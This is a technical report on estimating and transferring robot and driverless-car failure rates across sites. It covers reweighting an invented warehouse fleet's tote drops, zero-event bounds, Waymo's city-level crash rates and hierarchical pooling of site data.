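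The active plans typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy that random testing reached in 100 trials. On a second measure, which also takes into account how realistic the uncertainty estimates are, they typically needed 50 to 65 fewer. Their results also varied less from run to run, which matters to an operator who will test only once.

Liao and colleagues still call random testing a strong baseline, and part of the saving may come from the model used to analyse the trials rather than the choice of trials. They always analysed the random trials with a Gaussian process, a model that fits a smooth surface, whereas some of the active plans used neural networks.

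The replay also treats the single recorded score for each combination as its true score, because the policy seemed to behave consistently when the researchers repeated a trial. Other policies may be less consistent. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, accidentally ran the same block of ten trials twice, ten minutes apart. The policy succeeded seven times in each block, but the outcomes agreed at only six of the ten object placements, about as many as expected by chance.

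The raw average of deliberately chosen trials does not estimate any site's rate. In *ROBOGATE*, one simulated arm succeeded in 33.3% of trials spread evenly over the conditions, and in 63.9% of further trials concentrated where success and failure were both common. The combined figure of 48.6% depends on how many trials of each kind the plan contained. To estimate the rate for site F, an operator should instead weight the fitted model's prediction for each combination of conditions by that combination's share of F's mix.

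F's mix could also guide the choice of trials. Liao and colleagues weighted all combinations equally when they judged accuracy, but one of the rules they describe, expected predictive information gain, can target any distribution of conditions. With F's mix as the target, the rule would assign few trials to conditions that F will rarely have.

Active testing like this does not measure a hazard rate. A hundred one-minute trials add up to 1.7 hours of operation. At the rate in A's crowded aisles, 2 drops per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing even one drop in that time is about 1 in 300. Active testing can find conditions in which a policy does its task badly, and those may deserve attention for safety too, but measuring the hazard rate requires counting hazardous events over far more hours.

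### Which conditions have mattered most

In the trials by Liao and colleagues, performance was most sensitive to the object's position, slightly less to the camera's, and least to table height. But the object moved by about 6 inches, the camera by about 2.5 feet and the table by 1 inch, so the ranking might change if the table moved further.

They also report that the effects of different conditions roughly added up, but another result in the same paper fits that poorly. In part of the pot task, lowering the table from 3 inches to 1 reduced the score by 0.63 points out of 6 with the camera behind the scene, and by 2.83 points with the camera on the right. Estimating the effects of table height and camera position separately and adding them would therefore be risky.

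Moving the target object also caused the largest loss for 11 of 14 policies in *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark. Results for cameras are less consistent. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which simulates changes in how the robot is set up, eight policies at one level of severity averaged 45% success when the main camera moved, 85% when the table height changed and 89% when the wrist camera shifted. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, found nearly the opposite. Success usually required the wrist camera to stay near its normal position, while the policies tolerated more movement of the external camera.

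The choice of policy probably explains some of this. On one set of tasks in *LIBERO-RIG*, Cosmos Policy succeeded 84% of the time after the main camera was moved, while X-VLA succeeded less than 1% of the time. The task also matters. In the real-robot trials in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained to tolerate new camera positions succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts with a laptop lid but 14 of 30 with a headphone stand.

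Lighting is even harder to rank. Policies in *RoboLab* succeeded 90–100% of the time under varied lighting, including a 500-fold change in intensity. But on a real robot, *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports that turning off the lights in the test enclosure cut one policy's success rate at folding a towel from 60% to 7%, with 15 trials in each condition.

An operator can use these studies to decide what to test first, and object position and cameras look like good candidates. The operator still has to measure the sizes of the effects on its own policy.

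The ranking of conditions also depends on which event is counted. Li and colleagues found that clutter cut the success rate of π0.5 from 70% to 61% and raised the share of trials with a collision from 12% to 32%. Rewording the instructions lowered success by a similar amount, 7 percentage points on a subset of the tasks, but raised the share of trials with a collision by only 5 points.

Papers define "collision" differently. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) count any contact with an object that isn't part of the task, and π0 collided in 84% of their cluttered simulated scenes. Li and colleagues count a contact only if it noticeably moves or tilts such an object, or presses on furniture with more than 10 newtons, and they report a collision rate of 45% for π0. The scenes also differed, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

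Most of these studies measure only whether the robot completes its task. The collision counts are more relevant to safety, but knocking over a simulated bottle is still very different from dropping a tote where people walk. The tote fleet's operator therefore has to estimate the effect of crowding from actual drops, and there are only four at A.

### Reweighting site A's drops to site F's mix

Suppose F's timetable implies that its robots will spend half their time in crowded aisles. As before, pᵢ is the share of A's time in condition i and qᵢ is the share at F. Condition i has xᵢ drops in tᵢ hours at A, and A's hours total T, so pᵢ = tᵢ/T. If A's rates hold at F, the estimate for F is

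R = Σ qᵢxᵢ/tᵢ = (1/T) Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = qᵢ/pᵢ

Reweighting therefore means counting each of A's drops wᵢ times. The weight wᵢ is above 1 for conditions that will be more common at F than at A, and below 1 for those that will be rarer.

| Aisles | Hours at A | Drops at A | Share at A | Share at F | Weight | Weighted drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 9,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
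| Crowded | 1,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4 | 1 | 1 | | 11.1 |

The 11.1 weighted drops in 10,000 hours give a rate of 1.1 per 1,000 hours, the same as averaging A's two rates gave in the first section. Two of the four drops account for 90% of that rate.

The standard error shows the cost of leaning on two drops. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so xᵢ is also an estimate of the variance of xᵢ. Multiplying a count by wᵢ multiplies its variance by wᵢ². The variance of R is therefore about

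(1/T²) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ = (0.56² × 2 + 5² × 2)/10,000²

The square root is 0.71 per 1,000 hours. A's own rate of 0.4 has a standard error of only 0.2.

With so few events, the standard error doesn't directly give an accurate upper bound. Applying the equal-plausibility prior separately to quiet and crowded aisles gives a 95% upper bound for F of about 3.3 drops per 1,000 hours. The other common prior from the first section, with a = ½, gives 2.9. The bound for A under the equal-plausibility prior was 0.92.

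Another way to express the loss is the effective sample size, the number of hours at F that would be as informative as A's reweighted hours. Suppose for simplicity that every condition had the same rate λ. The variance of R would then be λ Σ qᵢ²/tᵢ, while t hours of direct operation at F would give a variance of λ/t. Setting the two equal gives

t = 1 / Σ (qᵢ²/tᵢ) = 1 / (0.5²/9,000 + 0.5²/1,000) = 3,600 hours

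So reweighting has reduced A's 10,000 hours to 3,600. All 10,000 hours would count if F had the same mix as A, but only the 1,000 crowded hours would count if F's robots worked entirely in crowded aisles.

The effective sample size of 3,600 hours overstates the precision of this estimate. The formula assumes equal rates, but the crowded hours have both the larger weight and the higher rate, which makes the estimate noisier. At F's estimated rate, about 2,200 hours of direct operation would give the same standard error of 0.71. The effective sample size is still useful for planning because an analyst can calculate it before any drops have occurred. For example, another 9,000 quiet hours at A would raise it only to about 3,800, while another 1,000 crowded hours would raise it to about 6,500.

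F's mix is a forecast. Each additional 10 percentage points of crowded time adds 0.18 drops per 1,000 hours to the estimate, so a crowded share between 30% and 70% gives 0.76 to 1.5 drops per 1,000 hours. This uncertainty is smaller than the one from A's four drops, and the operator can reduce it by watching the aisles at F for a few weeks.

### A bound for records with no events

The standard error formula doesn't work when there are no events, because it gives zero. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, solve this problem for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when a measurement such as temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. Engineers test such a system with simulated emergencies and expect no failures. They ran 5,000 of these tests on the system for Sizewell B, a British power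 station, to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The usual calculation is valid only if each kind of emergency makes up the same share of the tests as it will of real emergencies.

Bishop and Povyakalo drop that requirement by looking for the worst case. In the version for operating time, condition i has tᵢ hours without an event and an unknown rate λᵢ. The probability of seeing no events anywhere is e^(−Σλᵢtᵢ). For a 95% bound, keep every set of rates that makes this probability at least 5%, which means

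Σ λᵢtᵢ ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.0

Among those sets, find the one that gives the new site the highest rate, Σ qᵢλᵢ. The 3.0 works like a budget. Raising λᵢ by one unit uses up tᵢ of the budget and adds qᵢ to the site's rate. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the condition with the largest ratio of qᵢ to tᵢ, and the bound is

R ≤ ln 20 × max(qᵢ/tᵢ)

Site E had no drops in 1,000 hours. Suppose 900 of those hours were quiet and 100 were crowded. The formula gives a bound of 3 drops per 1,000 hours for E's own mix, the same as the ordinary bound. It gives 3.0 × 0.5/100, or 15 per 1,000 hours, for F's even mix. This equals the bound for 200 hours without a drop, 100 crowded and 100 quiet to match F's mix, so E's other 800 quiet hours do not lower it.

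Putting the effective sample size into the ordinary bound can give a figure that is too low. For E's hours and F's mix, the effective sample size is 360 hours, which would give 8.3 per 1,000 hours, little more than half the correct figure. The effective sample size is calculated on the assumption that all conditions share one rate, but an upper bound has to allow for the possibility that all the danger is in the crowded aisles. Bishop and Povyakalo show that an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which is equivalent to this calculation, can fail badly.

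In the paper's example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of demand, but only six tests cover the rarest kind. If real demands come in the same proportions as the tests, the 95% bound is 1 failure per 1,000 demands. If the rarest kind instead makes up 10.2% of demands, up from 0.2%, the bound is 51 per 1,000 by the conservative formula, 40 by an exact calculation and about 6 by Ehrenberger's formula. The paper prints 2.07 for Ehrenberger's formula, apparently because the calculation left out the factor ln 20. Fairly few extra tests are needed to limit the increase. After 300 more tests of the rarest kind, a shift of ten percentage points towards any one kind of demand can raise the bound to only about 2.3 times its original value.

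The formula doesn't apply to site A, which has had drops. A simple, cautious alternative is to calculate a 97.5% upper bound for each kind of aisle, so that the chance of either bound being too low is at most 5%. The bounds are 0.80 and 7.2 per 1,000 hours, and averaging them for F's even mix gives 4.0. This is somewhat higher than the Bayesian 3.3 because it allows for both rates being near their upper limits at once.

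### Conditions with no data

F has a ramp with no counterpart at A. If robots spent 5% of their time on it, its weight would be 0.05 divided by zero, and the Bishop and Povyakalo bound becomes infinite for the same reason. A regression on floor slope could estimate the failure rate on the ramp, but only by extrapolating from slopes of 0–3% to a slope of 5%.

When failures are counted per attempt, an untested condition that makes up 5% of attempts can add at most 5 percentage points to the failure rate, because a failure probability can't exceed 1. This bound may be good enough for missed grasps, but it is too loose to help with hazardous events that must be rarer than one in a thousand.

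For rates per hour, the operator has to assume an upper limit u for the missing condition. If F's robots divide the other 95% of their time evenly between quiet and crowded aisles, the estimate in drops per 1,000 hours is at most

0.95 × 1.11 + 0.05u = 1.06 + 0.05u

With u = 10 this is 1.6, and with u = 50 it is 3.6. The value of u might come from an engineering argument about how the gripper holds a tote on a slope, or from simulated trials. In both cases it is an assumption, and the 95% attached to the other conditions doesn't cover it. Reporting the two terms separately is clearest, because a reader who doubts u can then substitute another value.

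It often helps to work backwards from the drop rate the operator can accept. If that is 2 drops per 1,000 hours, the drop rate on ramps must be below about 19 per 1,000 hours, ignoring the uncertainty in the first term. About 160 hours on ramps without a drop would support that at 95% confidence. The operator can also keep robots off the ramp until someone has tested it, which removes the ramp term.

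### Conditions nobody recorded

Reweighting can't correct for a difference between the sites that nobody recorded, and neither can more operating hours at A. An unrecorded condition doesn't bias the estimate if it doesn't affect the failure rate, or if it is equally common at both sites within each recorded condition.

Cowling's experiment shows how easily engineers can record the wrong condition. Four learned policies each attempted the same pick-and-place task on a real arm ten times at about 520 lux and ten times at about 45 lux. They succeeded in 20 of 40 trials in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The change in light probably made little difference because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. The room was 11.5 times darker, but images from the front camera were only 3% darker and those from the wrist camera 19% darker.

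The 95% interval for the change in success runs from a 23-point fall to a 19-point rise. The experiment had only ten trials per policy in each light, so a fall from 70% to 40% for one policy would be statistically significant only about 12% of the time. Cowling also didn't repeat the trials with the exposure locked. But the image measurements don't depend on the success counts, and they show that a light meter can be a poor guide to the images a policy receives.

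The ODD for the tote fleet includes light at the tote but not the cameras' exposure settings, which Cowling warns can reset unnoticed when someone reconnects a camera. Suppose drops in crowded aisles are four times as frequent when the exposure is fixed, and that it was fixed for 10% of A's crowded hours but will be for 60% of F's. The rate in F's crowded aisles will then be

(0.4 + 0.6 × 4)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 4) = 2.15

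times the rate in A's. F's overall rate will be 2.3 drops per 1,000 hours, about double the reweighted estimate, and A's logs would give no hint of it.

An operator who can't identify the unrecorded condition can still calculate how large its effect would have to be to matter. If the drop rate in F's crowded aisles is g times the rate in A's, F's overall rate is 0.11 + g drops per 1,000 hours. To stay within a limit of 2, g can be at most about 1.9. This doesn't allow for the uncertainty from the small number of drops.

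There is some evidence on how large such gaps tend to be, though it comes from social science. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. It used results from one site to predict results at another, adjusting for participants' recorded characteristics, such as age, gender and education. The prediction intervals missed the actual results too often, so the recorded characteristics did not account for all the differences between sites. However, on a common scale, the unexplained difference was often smaller than the recorded difference. The size of the recorded difference could therefore help to set the margin for the unexplained one.

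This is encouraging for a fleet of identical robots in similar warehouses, where many small differences might behave in the same way. It's less relevant to a site that was deliberately set up differently, for example with another camera. Jin and colleagues limit the finding to sites that were trying to do the same thing.

The tote fleet allows a more direct check, because A's rates can also be used to predict drops at sites that already have records. The highest rate they can produce for any site is 2.0 drops per 1,000 hours, the rate in crowded aisles. Site D's raw rate is exactly 2.0, so crowding alone would fully explain it only if D's robots worked in crowded aisles all the time. If D's log showed that they spent 30% of their hours there, the predicted count for D's 3,000 hours would be 2.3 drops. D had 6, and six or more would occur about 3% of the time if A's rates were exactly right.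 Because those rates rest on four drops, they aren't exact, and the mismatch would be weaker evidence than that. It would still be a good reason to check D's camera images for something that A doesn't have.

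## How much failure rates have differed between real sites

In the invented tote fleet, raw drop rates range from zero at site E to 2.0 per 1,000 hours at site D. Records from real fleets can show whether differences that large are normal. The relevant measure is the between-site spread, which is how much the true failure rate varies from site to site, excluding chance. Estimating it requires failure counts and exposure for each site, from a system that stayed much the same. The records for Waymo's driverless cars come closest to meeting these requirements.

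### Waymo's crash rates in five cities

Waymo's Safety Impact page gives the miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026 and their rate of surface-street crashes with a reported injury, regardless of fault. Multiplying the two gives the number of crashes. The human benchmark is Waymo's estimate of how often human drivers would have had such crashes in the same areas.

| City | Million miles | Injury crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the benchmark |
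|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 29% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 35% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 16% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 13% |

Waymo's highest crash rate, in Los Angeles, is 1.7 times its lowest, in Austin. If all five cities had the same true rate, chance would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time. The 183 crashes are therefore consistent with either no difference or a moderate difference between the cities' true rates. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed varies less, from 0.23 per million miles in Atlanta to 0.32 in San Francisco, though Atlanta's figure comes from only two crashes.

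If an analyst had predicted each city's injury rate from the combined record of the other four, the prediction for San Francisco would have been within 2% of the actual rate. The actual rate would have been 41% higher than predicted in Los Angeles and 24% lower in Austin.

Human crash rates differ much more, with San Francisco's benchmark 3.4 times Phoenix's. Waymo's Phoenix rate, used unchanged, would have underpredicted its San Francisco rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by only about 15%. Multiplying the Phoenix rate by 3.4, on the assumption that human crash rates measure how difficult each city is, predicts 1.9, nearly three times the actual rate.

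The types of crash may explain this. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Dangerous intersections could therefore raise a city's human crash rate a lot without adding many Waymo crashes. Similarly, scaling a robot's drop rate by how often staff drop totes at each warehouse could be misleading, because people and robots may drop them for different reasons.

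### How to make the human benchmark comparable

The human benchmark is itself a transferred rate, and it needs several corrections before it can be used to compare cities. A national average would be a poor benchmark because human drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research reported by Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways.

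It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the human total, so both cars must be in the count. Nationally, this raises the rate for police-reported crashes from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles. For injury crashes, Waymo also corrects for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Finally, it reweights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, using the method of Chen and colleagues described in the first section.

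People may report crashes more often in some cities than in others, which would explain part of the gap between the human crash rates. Human crash risk is also higher at night, especially at weekends, but the benchmark uses annual average mileage, so Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) uses a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks by hour and day. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) adds separate benchmarks for freeways.

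The choice of event and benchmark can reverse the order of the cities. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 35% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 76% fewer in Phoenix. In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five cities. The two analyses count different events, cover different years and build the benchmark differently, so both can be right.

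IIHS also found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about 2.3 crashes over that distance at the overall rate of 4.06 per million miles given by Smart Cities Dive, so one crash more or less would change the result by over 40 percentage points. Waymo has now driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, where its injury rate is the lowest of the five cities.

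### Matching the miles to the crashes

Jang found a much larger spread in 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. Crash rates ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin, a 3.5-fold difference. These are crashes of any severity that Waymo had to report to the federal regulator, so many are minor.

Most of that range comes from the denominators. Jang had only an approximate total mileage and split it between the cities by their shares of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. Phoenix is Waymo's oldest market, so it has 40% of those miles but a much smaller share of recent driving. EVMagz gives each city's total up to June 2025. Subtracting these from the June 2026 totals gives the miles driven in roughly the period when the crashes happened, and Phoenix's share of those is 27%.

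| City | Crashes | Jang's rate per million miles | Rate with recent shares of the miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

The corrected rates differ by a factor of about 1.7, similar to the range for injury crashes, and Austin no longer has the highest rate. With 648 crashes, even this smaller range is far wider than chance would produce if the new mileages are roughly right. Rates therefore probably do differ between cities, at least for minor crashes.

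Software may explain part of that difference and part of the difference in injury rates. Waymo's page combines data from all its software releases, and about half of Phoenix's miles were driven before July 2025, compared with 15% of Austin's. The difference between the two cities' lifetime rates may therefore partly reflect older software in Phoenix's data.

### The same robot system in an office and a care home

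STRANDS, a European research project, tested mobile robots that ran for weeks at a time. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports on four deployments, held in 2014 and again in 2015 at a security company's offices in England and an elderly care home in Vienna. All four used the same model of robot and the same core software, which the researchers improved between the two years.

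A run ended when the robot had a failure it could not recover from or needed an expert to step in. The table counts each run's end as one failure.

| Deployment | Days of operation | Failures | Per 10 days | Per 10 km | Per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 20.8 | 18 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Offices, 2014 | 21.0 | 18 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 18.7 |
| Care home, 2015 | 27.3 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
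| Offices, 2015 | 35.1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In 2014 the care home and the offices had almost identical daily failure rates. In 2015 the care home's rate was 3.2 times that of the offices, but there were only seven failures in total that year, so a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.6 to 17. The change between years is much clearer, as the daily rate across both sites fell by a factor of nearly eight. Most failures in 2014 came from software that crashed or locked up, which could happen in any building, and the researchers largely fixed this before 2015.

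The comparison between sites depends heavily on the denominator. Per task, the care home's failure rate was half that of the offices in 2014 and 13 times that of the offices in 2015. The robots did different work at the two sites. Checking a door is quick, but offering information to residents can take tens of minutes, so a robot in the offices could do many more tasks in a day.

Failure rates also depend on which failures are counted. In 2015 the robots recovered from navigation failures 900 times, while only seven runs ended. In the offices, these recoveries clustered near doors and desks. Across the two sites, the robots also tried 263 times to free themselves after getting stuck on carpet, and only 16 of those attempts worked. A building without carpet would have no failures of that kind, so sites whose runs last equally long could still differ greatly in navigation failures.

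Hawes and colleagues also quote totals for the CoBots, four indoor robots that covered 1,006 km in 1,280 hours over three years. These totals can't be compared with the STRANDS failures. The CoBots made 3,199 runs, but they could not recharge themselves, so a run could end without a failure.

### Learned policies, warehouse fleets and humanoids

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of learned policies across institutions. Evaluators at seven universities tested seven generalist policies on the same type of robot arm, in 4,284 attempts. Each evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded a preference and a score for progress. The researchers combined these comparisons into a single ranking.

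This design is good for comparing policies but poor for comparing sites, because lower scores at one university might mean only that its evaluators chose harder tasks. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes it difficult to vary one condition at a time.

A conventional test, with 17 standard tasks and 44 attempts per policy, predicted the policies' overall ranking less accurately than the comparisons from the seven universities did. Results from a few fixed scenes may therefore fail to predict even which policy will do better elsewhere. It is uncertain how much more accurate the universities' comparisons were, because the researchers calculated the overall ranking from the same tasks that the universities had chosen.

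Commercial warehouse fleets have much more exposure. In December 2026, Boston Dynamics announced that its Stretch robots had unloaded 50 million boxes at customers' sites in North America and Europe and were handling about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*). The announcement doesn't include a failure count, so it is compatible with a drop rate of one in 10,000, which would mean 5,000 drops, or one in a million, which would mean 50. Amazon's figures for its shelving robot, described in the first section, do include failures, but they come from a single warehouse.

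Trials of humanoid robots have the opposite problem, since they include failures but very little exposure. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, summarises newsletter reports of two trials in November 2026. Six AGIBOT robots worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store and handled 1,730 tasks. Four finished the shift. One of the others walked out of the shop after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin, and another could not stock shelves. In the same week, two Xiaomi robots sorted parts in a factory for eight hours with no reported malfunctions, though the company did not disclose how many parts.

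Neely may be right to conclude that repetitive work in controlled settings is largely solved and that unplanned obstacles cause the trouble, but these trials are weak evidence for that. The AGIBOT robots had two failures in 96 to 144 robot hours. At that rate, two robots working for eight hours would have a 72–80% chance of finishing without a failure, so the Xiaomi result would be unsurprising even if the factory were no easier than the shop. The robots also came from different companies, so the trials can't separate the effect of the site from that of the machine.

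### How large the spread might be

The Waymo figures suggest that a well-tested system's failure rates can stay within a factor of two across several sites. The STRANDS results are compatible with that, but the counts are too small to rule out a much larger difference. If predictions for the tote fleet were only as wrong as those for Waymo's five cities, site F's rate would be between about 0.5 and 0.9 drops per 1,000 hours. The raw rates at the fleet's five existing sites vary more than that, probably not only by chance, so the fleet's underlying rates may well vary more than Waymo's.

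Waymo also chose its cities rather than sampling them at random, and it approves each software release before putting it on the road. None of the cities has much snow. An operator that installs robots wherever a customer has a warehouse could see larger differences between sites. Five cities also give little evidence of how bad an unusually bad site might be.

Published rates are also selective, because American operators have to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other companies accounted for 70 of the 159 police-reportable crashes that IIHS identified. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes companies that don't publish mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, but this method can't show how often crashes happen. If companies with good records are more willing to publish, the available figures will make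 failure rates look lower, and perhaps more uniform, than they are.

The robot records are also limited because they mostly cover task failures. A robot that stops on a carpet has failed, but it may not have endangered anyone. Two sites where robots stop at similar rates could have very different injury rates if people walk close to the robots at only one of them. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that teams log docking misses, network drops and recovery times from the start of a deployment. To compare hazard rates between sites, teams would also need to log hazardous events and the time robots spend near people.

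## Pooling failure data from several sites

The tote fleet's operator wants a drop rate for each of its five working sites and for site F. If it uses only each site's own record, site E gets an upper bound of 3 drops per 1,000 hours despite having had none. If it treats the five sites as one, every site gets the fleet's combined rate of 0.64, which hides site D's poor record. Partial pooling combines each site's own record with the rest of the fleet's, and the estimates for sites with the least data depend most on the rest of the fleet.

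Bull, Di Francesco and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling for Knowledge Transfer Across Engineering Fleets via Multitask Learning*, give similar reasons for partial pooling in fleets of trucks and wind turbines. Separate models are unreliable for groups with little data, while a single model for the whole fleet generalises poorly. They also warn of negative transfer, in which inappropriate sharing makes predictions worse than those from separate models.

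### Testing whether the sites differ

If every site had the same rate, the 18 drops would on average divide in proportion to hours: 6.4 at A, 3.9 at B, 5.1 at C, 1.9 at D and 0.6 at E. The chi-squared statistic compares these expected counts eᵢ with the actual counts xᵢ:

Σ (xᵢ − eᵢ)²/eᵢ = 13.3

With five sites, the statistic has 4 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value this large about 1% of the time. The approximation behind that figure is poor when expected counts are below about 5, as they are at three of the sites. An exact check assigns the same 18 drops to the sites at random, with probability proportional to each site's hours. The statistic is then at least 13.3 in about 1.3% of cases, so the conclusion holds.

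Most of the evidence that the sites differ comes from site D, which contributes 8.6 of the 13.3. Without D, the statistic for the other four sites is 4.9 on 3 degrees of freedom. If those sites had the same drop rate, chance would produce a value at least that large 18% of the time. But they had only 12 drops between them, too few to reveal moderate differences, so this result doesn't show that their rates are the same.

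### The gamma-Poisson model

The usual model for partial pooling of counts is a hierarchical model with two levels. At the lower level, site i has its own true rate λᵢ, and its number of drops in tᵢ hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢtᵢ. At the upper level, the sites' true rates come from a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, which has mean a/b and variance a/b².

In the first section, the gamma distribution was a prior that the analyst chose. Here the analyst estimates it from the sites. Once a and b are known, the arithmetic is the same as before, and the estimate for site i is

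(a + xᵢ)/(b + tᵢ) = wᵢ(xᵢ/tᵢ) + (1 − wᵢ)(a/b), where wᵢ = tᵢ/(b + tᵢ)

So the estimate is a weighted average of the site's raw rate and the fleet mean. Moving the raw rate towards the mean is called shrinkage. When a site has b hours of data, its raw rate and the fleet mean have equal weight.

To find a and b, the analyst has to separate true differences between sites from chance. The method of moments does this by subtracting the variation that chance alone would produce. Let m be the fleet's combined rate, rᵢ a site's raw rate, k the number of sites and T the total hours. The variance of the true rates is then about

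τ² = [Σ tᵢ(rᵢ − m)² − (k − 1)m] / (T − Σtᵢ²/T)

With hours in thousands, the fleet's between-site variance is τ² = (8.53 − 2.57)/20.5 = 0.29, which gives a standard deviation of 0.54 drops per 1,000 hours. A gamma distribution with mean m and variance τ² has parameters b = m/τ² = 2.21 and a = mb = 1.42. For each site, the fleet's experience therefore counts like an earlier record of 1.42 drops in 2,210 hours.

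| Site | Raw rate | Weight on the site's own rate | Partially pooled rate | 95% upper bound from the site alone | 95% upper bound with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 82% | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.00 | 73% | 0.90 | 1.97 | 1.51 |
| C | 0.25 | 78% | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| D | 2.00 | 58% | 1.42 | 3.95 | 2.38 |
| E | 0.00 | 31% | 0.44 | 3.00 | 1.17 |
| F | none yet | 0% | 0.64 | unknown | 1.70 |

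All rates are per 1,000 hours. Sites A and E have the same estimate, even though A had four drops and E had none, because E's short record lowers its estimate only part of the way from the fleet mean to zero. The other sites' data reduce E's upper bound by more than half.

The model lowers D's estimate from 2.0 to 1.42. This is reasonable on average, because the highest of several raw rates is usually partly due to bad luck. But if D has a real problem, the lower estimate understates it, so an operator deciding whether D is safe should also look at D's own record and try to find out why the totes fell.

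On average, the five estimates give 36% of their weight to the fleet mean. This share falls as the raw rates get further apart relative to their uncertainties. In *Bayesian hierarchical analysis of a multifaceted program against extreme poverty*, Charlot (2021) found average pooling of only about 3% across trials of one anti-poverty programme in six countries, because the results were so far apart relative to their standard errors. An earlier analysis of microcredit trials had found 30% to 50%. Charlot's model gave similar figures on the microcredit data, so the difference came from the data, not the model.

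### A rate for a site with no record

Site F has no data of its own, so its estimate is the fitted gamma distribution. Its mean is 0.64 drops per 1,000 hours, and 95% of such sites would have rates below 1.7.

An analyst who treated all the data as coming from one site would instead report the upper bound of 0.95 from the first section. That bound applies to the fleet's average rate, and site F's rate may differ from the average. Under the fitted distribution, about 22% of new sites would have rates above 0.95.

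More hours at the same five sites would not close the gap. If each site had ten times the hours and ten times the drops, the bound on the average would fall to 0.73. The upper value for F would rise slightly, to 1.9, because with larger counts, chance could explain less of the difference between sites.

*Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker, 2021) distinguishes within-sample prediction, which uses the early record of a group of machines to forecast further failures in that group, from new-sample prediction, which concerns units nobody has observed yet. Forecasting next year's drops at site A is within-sample prediction, so the result will depend mostly on A's own rate. Predicting the rate at site F is new-sample prediction, so its uncertainty includes the full spread between sites.

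### What exchangeability requires

The model assumes the sites are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason, before counting drops, to expect a higher rate at one site than at another. Exchangeable sites can still have very different rates, so D's six drops alone don't make it an exception. D would be an exception if the analyst had known before the count that it had the fleet's only polished floor.

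*Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) describes a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory made up of 48 very similar computers. One of them failed considerably more often than the rest, and it also differed in structure and usage. Those differences were a reason to expect a different failure rate even before seeing the data, so simple exchangeability was doubtful for that computer. Including such a machine also inflates the apparent spread in failure rates, which weakens the pooling of estimates for the others.

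In the tote fleet, site D has a large effect of this kind. Excluding it cuts the estimated between-site standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.23 and the upper value for F from 1.7 to 0.91. The operator can't exclude D just because its record is bad, since F may turn out badly for equally unforeseen reasons. The operator needs a reason that doesn't depend on the drop count, such as equipment at D that F will not have. Even then, giving D less weight may be better than excluding it.

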